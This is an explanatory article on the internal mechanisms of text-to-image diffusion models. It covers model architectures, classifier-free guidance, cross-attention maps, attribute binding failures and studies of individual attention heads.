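# Internal features and circuits of diffusion image generators

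## How a text-to-image diffusion model is built

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing the noise in steps. Several companies publish the weights of such models, the best known being the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families. Anyone who downloads the weights can record the numbers the network computes as it generates a picture, change some of them during the run, and see how the picture changes. Researchers have done this often since 2022, and they report layers that affect style more than content, vectors that add a smile to a face, and neurons on which the copying of a photograph seems to depend. Whether such findings hold for more than one model depends a good deal on how the network is built, and diffusion models differ in design more than one would expect from their shared name.

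### From prompt to picture

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The encoder is a separate, pretrained network that the model's builders usually leave unchanged. Most models use CLIP, T5 or both. CLIP pairs a text encoder with an image encoder, trained together on about 400 million captioned images so that a caption's vector lies close to the vector of its own picture and far from those of other pictures (Lu, 2026). T5 is a language model trained only on text. Both encoders mix information between tokens before the image network receives anything, so in the prompt "a red bicycle against a white wall", the vector for "bicycle" already carries some trace of "red".

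The image side starts from noise in a compressed grid of numbers called a latent. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the information in a digital image encodes detail that people don't notice, and they used an autoencoder to remove it. The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a 512×512 image becomes a 64×64 grid, an eightfold reduction on each side, with four numbers at each point. All the denoising happens on that grid, and the decoder runs once, at the end. Some generators work directly on pixels, but *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that they converge substantially more slowly in pre-training.

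To train the denoising network, its builders take the latent $x_0$ of a real image, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix the two into $z_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon$. The number $t$ sets the noise level: as it rises, $a_t$ falls and the noise takes over. The network then has to recover the noise from the mixture, and training minimizes

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right].$$

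Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $c$ stands for the prompt's vectors. The double bars denote the length of the error, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images with their captions, noise draws and noise levels. The objective has no term for objects, colours or styles, so if the network represents them, it does so because that helps it predict noise.

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use a variant called rectified flow, in which the mixture of data and noise follows a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the line's direction, $\epsilon-x_0$. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) rewrites this training loss as the noise-prediction loss with a weight that varies by noise level. It therefore does little harm to call these models diffusion models, as is common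 and as *ConceptAttention* (2025) does "for convenience".

To generate an image, the program starts with a latent of pure noise, and the network predicts the noise in it. Subtracting that prediction gives an estimate of the clean latent, $\hat{x}_0=(z_t-b_t\epsilon_\theta)/a_t$, which is blurry at first. The program uses this estimate to make a slightly less noisy latent and repeats. Each pass is called a denoising step, and an image takes from one to about fifty. Decoding $\hat{x}_0$ at an intermediate step is useful because it shows what the image would be if the process stopped there.

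Most multi-step generators also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method. During training they replace the condition at random with an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to predict noise with and without it. At each denoising step they run the network both ways and combine the results:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing).$$

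The user picks the guidance strength $w$. At $w=0$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction, and raising $w$ gives cleaner but less varied pictures. Many programs instead use the scale $s=1+w$ and write the same formula as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$.

Guidance complicates altering activations. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, found that when they added the same vector in both passes, the effects inhibited each other, so they added it in the pass with the prompt and subtracted it in the pass without. Suppose the vector shifts the predicted noise by the same amount $\delta$ in either pass, which is only roughly true of real networks. Adding it in both passes shifts the guided prediction by only $\delta$, because the difference between the passes stays the same. Adding it only in the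 pass with the prompt shifts the guided prediction by $s\delta$, where $s$ is the guidance scale, and using opposite signs, as Surkov and colleagues did, shifts it by $(2s-1)\delta$. At a scale of 8, these shifts are $\delta$, $8\delta$ and $15\delta$, so a steering strength is hard to interpret without the guidance scale.

### Attention and the residual stream

All of the networks below move information between positions by attention. Let the rows of $x$ be the vectors at the positions that receive information, and the rows of $y$ those at the positions that supply it. One attention head computes

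$$\mathrm{head}_h(x,y)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=xW_Q^{(h)},\quad K=yW_K^{(h)},\quad V=yW_V^{(h)}.$$

The three $W$ matrices are learned weights that produce a query for each receiving position, and a key and a value for each supplying position. Each query has length $d$. The product $QK^\top$ scores every query against every key, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. These weights form the attention map. For each receiving position, the head outputs the weighted average of the values. In self-attention, $y$ is the same as $x$. In cross-attention, $x$ holds the image positions and $y$ holds the prompt's tokens, so the map has one row per image position and one column per token.

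A layer has several heads with separate weights. It multiplies each head's output by another matrix, $W_O^{(h)}$, and adds the results. Textbooks more often describe joining the outputs end to end and multiplying once, but Lu gives both forms, and they are equivalent. The sum is more convenient here because an experimenter can delete one head's term and leave the others in place. The map shows where information comes from, but a position with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is tiny.

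Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position: $x_{\text{out}}=x_{\text{in}}+f(x_{\text{in}})$. This running total is called the residual stream. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) point out in *DifFRACT* that in FLUX.1, for a fixed denoising step, the vector at any depth is the input plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP layers (an MLP layer transforms each position separately). Researchers can therefore attribute part of the total to one layer, or remove that part. But removing it also changes the input of every later layer, so the effect on the picture is not just the loss of that term.

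### Three designs

**The U-Net.** Stable Diffusion 1.x and SDXL denoise with a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks its feature maps to a narrow middle and then enlarges them again. Skip connections carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. The convolutional blocks add in an embedding of the noise level. The transformer blocks apply self-attention, cross-attention to the prompt, and an MLP. The residual stream is less uniform than in a plain transformer because resolution changes and skip connections repeatedly interrupt it.

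*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) lists the differences between the versions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 have 860 million parameters in the U-Net and one CLIP text encoder, with a fixed length of 77 tokens. SDXL has 2.6 billion parameters in the U-Net and two CLIP-type encoders. It receives a pooled summary of the prompt as well as the token vectors. It also drops the lowest-resolution level, so the smallest grid for a 512-pixel image is 16×16 instead of 8×8.

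Cross-attention in the U-Net is useful to investigators because it gives a separate, readable map from each token to the image. The bottleneck, whose activations researchers call h-space, is an obvious place to look for compact descriptions of the image, but information can also bypass it through the shortcut connections.

**The diffusion transformer with cross-attention.** A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, commonly 2×2, and treats each patch as a token. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) introduced the design with a class label as the condition, and found that feeding the label in through the normalization layers worked better than cross-attention. Because a sentence carries more information than a class label, *PIXART-α* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) put cross-attention back, between the self-attention and the MLP of every block. Its network has 0.6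 billion parameters and takes 120 tokens from a T5 encoder with 4.3 billion, about seven times as many.

This design has no bottleneck, and every block has the same number of positions and the same vector length. That makes it easy to compare blocks at different depths, but harder to know which to study first. Information about the prompt reaches the image positions only through cross-attention, because the normalization layers carry only the noise level. Cross-attention is also the only route in Stable Diffusion 1.x, but not in SDXL, which also uses a pooled summary of the prompt.

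Esser and colleagues argue that feeding a fixed text representation into the network is not ideal. In their **multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT)**, text tokens and image tokens have separate weights, but attention runs over both sequences together and updates both. FLUX.1 has 19 of these double-stream blocks, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process the joined sequence with one set of weights. At 512×512 pixels, it processes 1,024 image tokens and 512 text tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream, and 13 of them have an extra attention layer for image tokens only.

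The image-to-token map of the older designs is still one of the four parts of the joint attention map, but its columns no longer have a fixed meaning. Halfway through FLUX.1, the vector at "bicycle" is no longer the text encoder's output, because many blocks have mixed in information from the image positions. This also makes the text positions a second place to look for what the model represents. The single-stream blocks have been studied less. Mazur and colleagues analyse only the double-stream blocks, which leaves out two thirds of the network.

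Many studies avoid part of this complexity by using a distilled model, which is trained to do in a few steps what the original does in many. SDXL Turbo needs one to four steps and uses no guidance by default. When it runs in one step, there is only one forward pass to explain, no earlier step affects the result, and an intervention is a plain addition. SDXL Turbo is still a different network from SDXL, so results have to be checked on the original. Surkov and colleagues found that their sparse features transferred to SDXL without retraining.

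The models people download today are newer than nearly all of these. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Image-2.1, which generates and edits images, in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) followed in October. It has 5.6 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Qwen-Image-2.1 and 12.9 billion for Krea 2, another open model. NVIDIA's timing tests used 50 steps for the base version and 16 for the distilled one, so a "few-step" model does not always run in one to four steps.

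Most internal studies use older models. In 2026, Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5-medium, both from 2024. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) is about small PixArt models trained from scratch on synthetic 128-pixel images. Of the models studied, FLUX.1 is the closest to newer ones, since the first Qwen-Image also uses joint attention, in 60 blocks (*AI-T2I*, 2026). A result from Stable Diffusion 1.4 describes a four-year-old U-Net, and a new experiment is needed to find out whether it applies to other models.

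### Evidence and measurements

If a component, such as an attention head or a vector in the residual stream, is active wherever the picture shows red, this correlation may mean that the component makes things red, or only that it responds to red that other parts have already determined.

If adding the vector while the model generates a blue car turns the car red, that is better evidence, because a change inside the network has caused a change in the picture. But the model may not rely on that vector when it generates a red car without intervention, since a large enough change to the network's activations can produce effects that never occur in normal use.

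Researchers use ablation to test the separate question of whether the model needs the component. They switch it off and check whether red disappears when the prompt asks for it. Red may survive even if the model normally uses the component, because a second component may also produce red. If the car vanishes along with the red, the ablation has probably just broken the picture, and an equally large random change would be a useful comparison.

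This work requires a way to score thousands of images. The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and a text, and a higher score means a closer match. LPIPS uses the internal features of an image-recognition network to measure how different two images look, and is zero for identical images. FID compares the feature statistics of a large set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, and lower is better. SSCD is used for copy detection. Surkov and colleagues plot CLIP similarity against LPIPS to evaluate edits. A good edit increases the image's CLIP similarity to the new prompt while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original small.

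None of these scores can replace looking at the images. When Podell and colleagues asked users to choose their favourite among four models, users picked the two SDXL versions about 85% of the time and Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 8%, yet neither FID nor the CLIP score reflected the improvement. Chen and colleagues also doubt that FID is an appropriate measure of image quality, and prefer human ratings. The CLIP score has a further weakness for Stable Diffusion 1.x, because the model itself uses a CLIP text encoder to process the prompt. If CLIP barely distinguishes "a red cube on a blue ball" from "a blue cube on a red ball", the generator may mix up the colours and the score may not reflect the mistake.

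## Cross-attention maps and the binding of words to image regions

A token's cross-attention map is its column of attention weights in one head at one denoising step, with one weight for each image position. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map over the picture, and for a word like "bicycle" the bright area often covers the bicycle. The map partly shows where the word acts on the image, though researchers had to run experiments that change the maps to establish this. A word can also affect parts of the picture far from the object it describes.

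### One patch and three tokens

Take a prompt with three tokens, "red", "cube" and "table", and a single patch of the image. Suppose the patch's query gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 with the three keys, after the division by $\sqrt d$. The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the sum:

$$\frac{(e^2,\;e^1,\;e^0)}{e^2+e^1+e^0}=\frac{(7.39,\;2.72,\;1.00)}{11.11}\approx(0.67,\;0.24,\;0.09).$$

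The head's output at this patch is then $0.67\,v_{\text{red}}+0.24\,v_{\text{cube}}+0.09\,v_{\text{table}}$. The map for "red" has the value 0.67 here, and the same calculation at every other patch gives the rest of the map.

Because the weights at a patch add up to one, raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others. If the score for "table" rises from 0 to 2, the weight of "red" falls from 0.67 to 0.42, even though the score for "red" is still 2. A token's weights across the picture don't have to add up to one. They can be close to zero everywhere, and then almost nothing of that token reaches the image through this head.

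The attention map for a real prompt also has columns for tokens that are not words. CLIP adds a marker at the start of the text, another at the end, and padding in the remaining places. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) found in *Attend-and-Excite* that Stable Diffusion consistently gives the start marker a high weight, so they remove it and reapply the softmax before comparing words.

### Pooling the maps

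Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a 50-step image produces 6,400 maps for every token. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combine them into one. Their method, DAAM, enlarges each map to the size of the image by interpolation and adds them all up:

$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{t,\ell,h}\tilde A^{(k)}_{t,\ell,h}(x,y),$$

where $\tilde A^{(k)}_{t,\ell,h}$ is the enlarged map of token $k$ at step $t$, layer $\ell$ and head $h$. To get a sharp outline, they keep the positions where $D_k$ is at least a fraction $\tau$ of its maximum.

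They tested the outlines on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 100 images generated from ordinary photo captions and 100 from captions whose nouns they had swapped at random. Annotators outlined by hand each object named in the prompt. The score is intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. The table gives average scores in percent, with $\tau=0.4$ for DAAM.

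| Method | Ordinary captions, 80 common classes | Ordinary captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as the outline | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| Mask2Former, trained on outlines of the 80 classes | 84.0 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, trained on outlines with text | 78.6 | 71.6 | 70.9 |

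DAAM does well for a method with no segmentation training, though unlike STEGO it has the advantage of using the prompt. Its performance drops only slightly on swapped nouns, even though such combinations rarely if ever appear in the model's training data. For words without a clear outline, Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the heat maps on a five-point scale. Raters scored the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives at about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". But a rater might accept the same map for "running" and for "quickly", and Tang and colleagues claim only that the maps are plausible.

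Adding up all the heads is crude. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, generated 100 animal pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged only the 30 heads most relevant to animals. At the same threshold, this scored 0.78, against 0.75 for DAAM and 0.62 for the 30 least relevant heads. The gain over DAAM is less certain than these scores suggest, because they chose the number 30 using the same pictures, and 20 heads did worse than all 128. But the heads clearly differ, and what each one responds to needs separate study.

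Pooled maps are also blurrier than a few well-chosen examples suggest. In 1,000 captions, Tang and colleagues found that the map outlines for two unrelated words in the same prompt had an average intersection over union of 47.5%, compared with 66.6% for two words that refer to the same thing. So a 50% overlap between "cube" and "blue" is roughly what two unrelated words would produce.

### Keeping the maps and changing the words

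DAAM records cross-attention during an ordinary run. A patch that already looks like a cat tends to produce a query that matches the key for "cat", so the map would fall on the cat even if the map had no influence on where the cat appeared.

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) changed the attention maps directly, an experiment that DAAM lacks. They used Imagen, a Google model that generates a 64×64-pixel image and then enlarges it, and ran two prompts from the same random seed, such as "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake". Here $M$ and $V$ are the attention maps and values for the original prompt, and $M^*$ and $V^*$ are those for the new one. The second run would normally compute $M^*V^*$ in each cross-attention layer. They replaced $M^*$ with $M$ at each step, so that it computed $MV^*$. The old maps then determined which patches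 received content from the new words.

When Prompt-to-Prompt reused the cross-attention maps from the lemon cake image to generate a pumpkin cake, the new cake kept the lemon cake's shape and position, and the background changed little. Without those maps, the same seed and pumpkin prompt produced a completely different structure. The two runs differed only in their maps, so the maps caused the difference in layout. Prompt-to-Prompt therefore provides causal evidence, which a DAAM heat map cannot do however well it fits the object.

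When Hertz and colleagues kept only the maps of the word "butterfly", the butterfly stayed as it was while the rest of the scene changed. Multiplying one word's map by a number between −2 and 2 made a ball more or less fluffy. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt but kept the bicycle prompt's maps through every denoising step, the result was still a bicycle. Switching to the new prompt's maps after the early steps let the car take its own shape. The maps therefore carry an object's shape as well as its position, and the early steps determine most of the composition.

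Hertz and colleagues present only images as evidence, without scores over a large set of prompts. They also replaced the attention maps of all heads at once, so the experiment does not show which heads matter.

Tang and colleagues used the same technique to show that cross-attention maps don't capture all of a word's influence on the image. They started from "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and changed only the adjective, keeping all the maps fixed. With "metallic" the shed turned grey, and with "wooden" it became wooden. Changing the colour of a car also changed the tint of the street. Since the maps were fixed, these changes must have come through the value vectors. The map of "rusty" is broad, so its value vector may have reached the shed's patches directly, but the text encoder may also have mixed "rusty" into the vector for "shed". The experiment does not separate these two routes.

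### Three things called binding

Researchers use "binding" for at least three relationships, and a model can get one right and another wrong. *CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere", which involves all three.

The word "cube" should control some patches, and a cube should appear there. This often fails when two nouns are similar. Tang and colleagues generated 1,000 images of two objects each, and both objects appeared in 52% of the images for nouns of the same kind, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and in 61% for unrelated nouns. The overlap between the two words' maps was 46.7% for similar nouns and 22.9% for unrelated ones. When the overlap was high, at most 36% of the images were correct, compared with more than 70% when it was low. Overlapping maps could cause the failure, but the overlap could equally be a result of it,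 because if the image has no zebra, the map for "zebra" has to fall on something else. In an example from Chefer and colleagues with a cat and a frog, the frog is missing and its map highlights irrelevant parts of the picture.

An image generator can draw two objects in clearly separate places, with each word matched to its own region, and still swap their colours. *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation* (Trusca, Nuyts and colleagues, 2024) gives "a golden car and a red watch" as a prompt that can produce a golden watch and a red car. The paper distinguishes this from leakage, where one attribute spreads to several objects, as when "a golden ingot and fish" produces a golden ingot and a goldfish.

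A relation such as "to the left of" belongs to neither object alone, and swapping the two nouns reverses its meaning. No single patch of the image corresponds to it. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) asked for a chicken on the right of a suitcase and got an image in which both objects looked right but the chicken stood on top of the suitcase. Studies of small transformers have traced how a model turns a relation word into positions, which is more a question about circuits than about attention maps.

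"A red cube and a blue sphere" is a good test of the second kind, because cubes and spheres have no usual colour. A failure on "a blue banana" is harder to interpret. When Yamaki and colleagues asked for a blue banana and a green vase, they got a yellow banana and a blue vase. The blue had leaked to the vase, but the banana may also have been yellow because bananas nearly always are in training images. Trusca and colleagues control for this in a set of 200 prompts. They choose pairs of objects that each occur with both attributes in a large collection of annotated photographs, and write each prompt in two versions, with the attributes swapped in the second. They then check whether a separate classifier can pick the version that produced the image, which guessing would get right half the time.

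### Neglected objects

Chefer and colleagues use the term "catastrophic neglect" for cases where the model leaves out one of the objects in the prompt. Their explanation follows from the arithmetic above, since each patch must divide its weight among the tokens, but a token may not get much weight from any patch.

Their method, also called Attend-and-Excite, corrects this during generation. At each step it averages the 16×16 maps over heads and layers, and smooths each map slightly so that one isolated bright patch does not count as an object. For the object words $s$ in a set $S$, it then computes

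$$\mathcal L=\max_{s\in S}\left(1-\max_i A^{s}_i\right),\qquad z_t'=z_t-\alpha_t\nabla_{z_t}\mathcal L,$$

where $A^s_i$ is the weight of word $s$ at patch $i$ and $\alpha_t$ is a step size. Suppose "cat" reaches 0.7 at its best patch and "frog" only 0.1. The two terms are 0.3 and 0.9, so the loss is 0.9, and the update changes the latent to strengthen "frog". At the next step another word may be the weakest.

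The updates run only during the first 25 of 50 steps, since later steps no longer change where objects are. At three of these steps, the program repeats the update until every object word exceeds a minimum attention value, which rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and then 0.8. Requiring 0.8 at the start would take so many updates that the latent might no longer resemble anything from training, and the image would become incoherent.

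For the evaluation, Chefer and colleagues wrote 276 prompts from 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colours, and generated 64 images for each. They used CLIP to score the two subjects in each prompt separately and kept the lower score, because a picture of a cat alone can score well on the whole prompt "a cat and a dog". According to the figures in *AI-T2I*, the lower score rose from 0.213 to 0.248 for pairs of animals and from 0.235 to 0.270 for pairs of coloured objects. In a survey of 65 people, with ten prompts of each type, respondents chose Attend-and-Excite over Stable Diffusion and two other methods about 91% of the time for pairs of animals, and 78% and 77% of the time for the other two types.

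The colours also improved, although the loss contains no colour words. Chefer and colleagues suggest that the vector for "cat" in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat" already contains information from "blue", so strengthening "cat" also brings in the blue. If so, the text encoder had linked the colour to the right noun, at least in these prompts, and the U-Net had made too little use of that information.

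This is less direct causal evidence than Prompt-to-Prompt, because Attend-and-Excite changes the maps only by changing the latent. The frog might appear because its map is stronger, or because the gradient has pushed the latent toward something that looks like a frog and therefore also matches the key of "frog". Either way, the encoder's output stays the same, so the neglected word must have been available to the U-Net.

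A strong map does not guarantee a well-formed object, either. *AI-T2I* shows Attend-and-Excite blending a cat with a turtle because its loss does nothing to keep the two words' maps apart. Another method put a rabbit's ears on a bird's body because the map for "rabbit" had several separate peaks. *AI-T2I* adds one loss that pulls a word's peaks together and another that pushes the centres of different words' maps apart. Among the failures that Chefer and colleagues report for Attend-and-Excite, unusual combinations such as an elephant with a sombrero tended to look like paintings.

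### What the text encoder mixes in

The competing explanation is that binding errors arise in the text encoder, before the U-Net starts. CLIP learned to match captions to images, which it can usually do without recording which colour belongs to which noun. *TIE* (2026) uses the entropy of a token's vector in the encoder to indicate whether the concept will be missing from the image, and the attention between an adjective and its noun to indicate how strongly they are bound. Both can be measured before image generation begins. If they predict failures, some of the cause must lie in the encoder, though the correlation would not show how much.

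CLIP's text encoder also limits how colours can leak between words, because it computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it. In "a red cube and a blue sphere", the vector for "sphere" may therefore carry information about "red", but the vector for "cube" cannot carry any about "blue". A red sphere could result from this encoding, whereas a blue cube must have another cause, such as the attention map for "blue" or "sphere" spreading over the cube. Counting the two errors separately would be an easy way to compare these explanations.

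Information about a word can also reach an image patch through tokens that are not words. The end marker comes after the whole prompt, so its vector can contain information from every word, and any patch can draw on that vector without this showing in the maps of "red" or "cube". In *Padding Tone* (2025), Toker and colleagues replaced every vector except the end marker's with those from an empty prompt. The CLIP score fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL. This shows that the objects mostly survive, but not whether the bindings do, because the CLIP score can miss swapped colours.

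The same study is mainly about padding, which programs add only to make every prompt the same length. To find out whether padding carries meaning, Toker and colleagues encoded a second prompt made entirely of padding, so its vectors could not contain anything about the user's words. They replaced either the word vectors or the padding vectors of a real prompt with vectors from the padding-only prompt, and generated images from the result. They tested six models, using 500 prompts and ten images per prompt. The outcome depended on how the encoder was trained and on the type of attention.

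In Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, whose text encoders were frozen during training, the padding carried almost no information. It carried more in two models whose encoders were trained along with the image network. One of these was LLaMA-UNet, which uses a language model as its encoder. Toker and colleagues generated images from only the padding or only the words, then compared them with images from the full prompt using KID, a relative of FID for which lower means closer. For LLaMA-UNet, the distance was 0.48 with only the padding and 7.37 with only the words, which suggests that the padding held more of the information needed to generate the image.

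FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 also have unchanged encoders, and their padding starts empty. But joint attention updates all the text positions, so the network can store information in the padding during denoising. To test this in FLUX, Toker and colleagues repeated the replacement before every attention block at every denoising step. Images made with only the padding had a CLIP similarity of 0.72 to the images from the full prompt, compared with 0.91 for only the words and 0.46 for only clean padding. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone gave a cosy picture that otherwise did not match the prompt.

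This limits what a word's heat map can show. In Stable Diffusion 2, the map for "cube" omits information that reaches the image through the end marker, and in FLUX it also omits information that the network stores in the padding. Methods designed for joint attention, such as ConceptAttention, compute their maps differently.

### Encoder or attention

If CLIP were the main problem, a model that encodes prompts with a language model should bind attributes much better. Yamaki and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison, between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Sana, a diffusion transformer with 0.6 billion parameters that uses Google's language model Gemma 2 as its text encoder. They also added several corrections to both models. StructureDiffusion changes the text encoding by encoding each noun phrase separately. SynGen changes the attention maps. It uses a parser to find which adjective belongs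 to which noun, and a loss to align the maps of each pair. CCG Diffusion, their own method, also starts from a parse and changes both the text encoding and the attention maps. Automatic evaluators scored ten images per prompt, with 300 prompts per category. The colour and position columns use different evaluators, so scores are comparable only within a category.

| Intervention | Stable Diffusion 1.4, colour | Sana, colour | Stable Diffusion 1.4, position | Sana, position |
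|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.379 | 0.680 | 0.115 | 0.314 |
| StructureDiffusion | 0.359 | 0.476 | 0.108 | 0.287 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.576 | 0.690 | 0.104 | 0.331 |
| SynGen | 0.715 | 0.802 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
| CCG Diffusion | 0.742 | 0.807 | 0.305 | 0.453 |

The top row favours the encoder account, since Sana is far ahead without any help. But Sana also has a different image network and much newer training, so we cannot use this comparison to attribute the gap to any one of these differences.

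The colour scores for Stable Diffusion are evidence against the encoder account. With SynGen, the model scores higher than an unassisted Sana while still using CLIP as its encoder. SynGen's parser supplies information that CLIP may have lost about which colour goes with which noun, but Attend-and-Excite receives only a list of nouns and still raises the score from 0.379 to 0.576. Some of that rise probably comes from generating objects that would otherwise be missing and so couldn't have the right colour. Even so, CLIP's vectors seem to contain more information about binding than the U-Net normally uses.

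If mixing in the encoder were the main cause, StructureDiffusion should help, but it doesn't on either model. This is weak evidence, because the method may be a poor way to supply a cleaner encoding. It averages the attention outputs for the separate phrases, and Chefer and colleagues found that its images look much like those of plain Stable Diffusion.

Attend-and-Excite and SynGen barely change position scores on either model, so correcting colour binding does not also correct position. CCG Diffusion adds a separate position loss that compares the centres of the two nouns' maps and pushes them into the order given in the prompt. Removing that loss lowered the position score by 0.177 on Stable Diffusion and 0.122 on Sana. Because the parser again supplies the relation, this shows that the maps can place two objects correctly, but not whether the encoder had passed the relation on.

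The best evidence for the encoder account comes from ambiguous sentences. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child may have the telescope. CCG Diffusion rewrites the sentence to match the meaning the user wants, either as "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" or as "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl". The two versions use nearly the same words in a different order. In a test on 74 such prompts, leaving out the rewriting lowered the share of correct images by 18 percentage points on Sana and by 4 points on Stable Diffusion, where the drop was not statistically significant. Yamaki and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemma's better representation of sentence structure. This explanation is reasonable and consistent with how CLIP was trained, but the two image networks differ here as well.

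A better text encoder does not remove the problem. Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses T5 as well as CLIP, and *TexTailor* (2026) includes examples where it confuses the colours of objects. In the same paper, Qwen-Image, which encodes prompts with a vision-language model, fails on "A blue cloud and a white sky". Typical colours may explain that failure better than either account, because the prompt reverses the colours in nearly every photograph of the sky.

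*ORCA* (2026) interprets the fact that these errors persist in models with T5 as a sign that the information is present, but in a form the image network has not learned to use. The noise-prediction objective does not directly reward using it, so ORCA also trains the image network to match features from a separate vision model, and uses the difference between the T5 and CLIP vectors to help select those features. In one of the three networks tested, it beat the best competing method with half as much training, and its largest gains were on attributes, spatial relations and prompts with several objects. The networks are small, and the score of 0.291 on GenEval, a benchmark for whether a picture contains what the prompt describes, is low in absolute terms.

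I think swapped colours and missing objects are due more to how the image network uses the text than to the text encoder, while the encoder is more to blame for errors where the meaning depends on word order. Measuring how much each contributes would require training the same image network twice on the same pictures, once with CLIP as the text encoder and once with a language model, and then applying the same attention corrections to both.

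## What individual cross-attention heads read and write

Pooled attention maps and Prompt-to-Prompt treat all of a network's cross-attention heads alike. Several groups have looked for individual heads that handle a particular property, such as colour, material or artistic style. A head selects which words each image position takes information from, and separately converts those words into vectors that the image network can use. Most early work studied only the selection.

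### Two halves of a head

With $x$ for the image positions and $c$ for the prompt's tokens, one head adds this to the residual stream:

$$\Delta x^{(h)}=A^{(h)}(x,c)\;c\,W_{OV}^{(h)},\qquad W_{OV}^{(h)}=W_V^{(h)}W_O^{(h)}.$$

The attention map $A^{(h)}$ depends on the query and key weights. Each row of $cW_{OV}^{(h)}$ corresponds to one token and is the vector that token would add to an image position if it had all the attention weight there. Researchers call these two factors the query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits.

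The attention map shows only where the head reads. Suppose two heads both give "red" a weight of 0.67 at the same patch. The first head's $W_{OV}$ might map the vector for "red" to one that later layers draw as a red surface, while the second head's might map it to one that makes the surface glossy. Their attention maps would look the same at that patch. Similarly, a new adjective could turn a shed grey while every map stayed fixed, because the new word's vector would change what the heads write.

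Stable Diffusion's token vectors stay fixed during denoising, so $cW_{OV}^{(h)}$ is the same at every step. If a head's contribution grows or shrinks between steps, its attention map must have changed.

The claim that a head is "for colour" would require evidence of three kinds:

- **Effect:** changing the head's output changes the colours in the picture.
- **Selectivity:** shapes and background stay mostly as they were, and equally large changes to other heads affect colour much less.
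- **Stability:** the same head matters for other colours, objects, prompts and seeds.

### Scoring heads by the words they read

Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored every head on 34 visual concepts, including colour, material, animals and weather. A language model supplied ten words for each concept. While Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated an image, they drew one word per concept at random, encoded each word separately and computed its key in the head they were scoring. They then used the image's queries to compute attention weights over these words instead of the prompt, and averaged the weights over all image positions. The concept with the highest average got one point for that head.

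They repeated this for 2,100 images and 50 denoising steps, which gave 105,000 votes per head. A concept's votes from all heads form its Head Relevance Vector (HRV), which they rescale so that its 128 entries add up to 128 and an average head scores 1. They count votes instead of summing attention weights because the average size of the raw scores varies by a factor of eight between heads, and the heads with large scores would otherwise dominate.

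The procedure never uses the value or output weights, so an HRV describes only what a head reads. It also depends on the list of concepts, because the procedure counts every head toward some concept on the list, even if none fits well.

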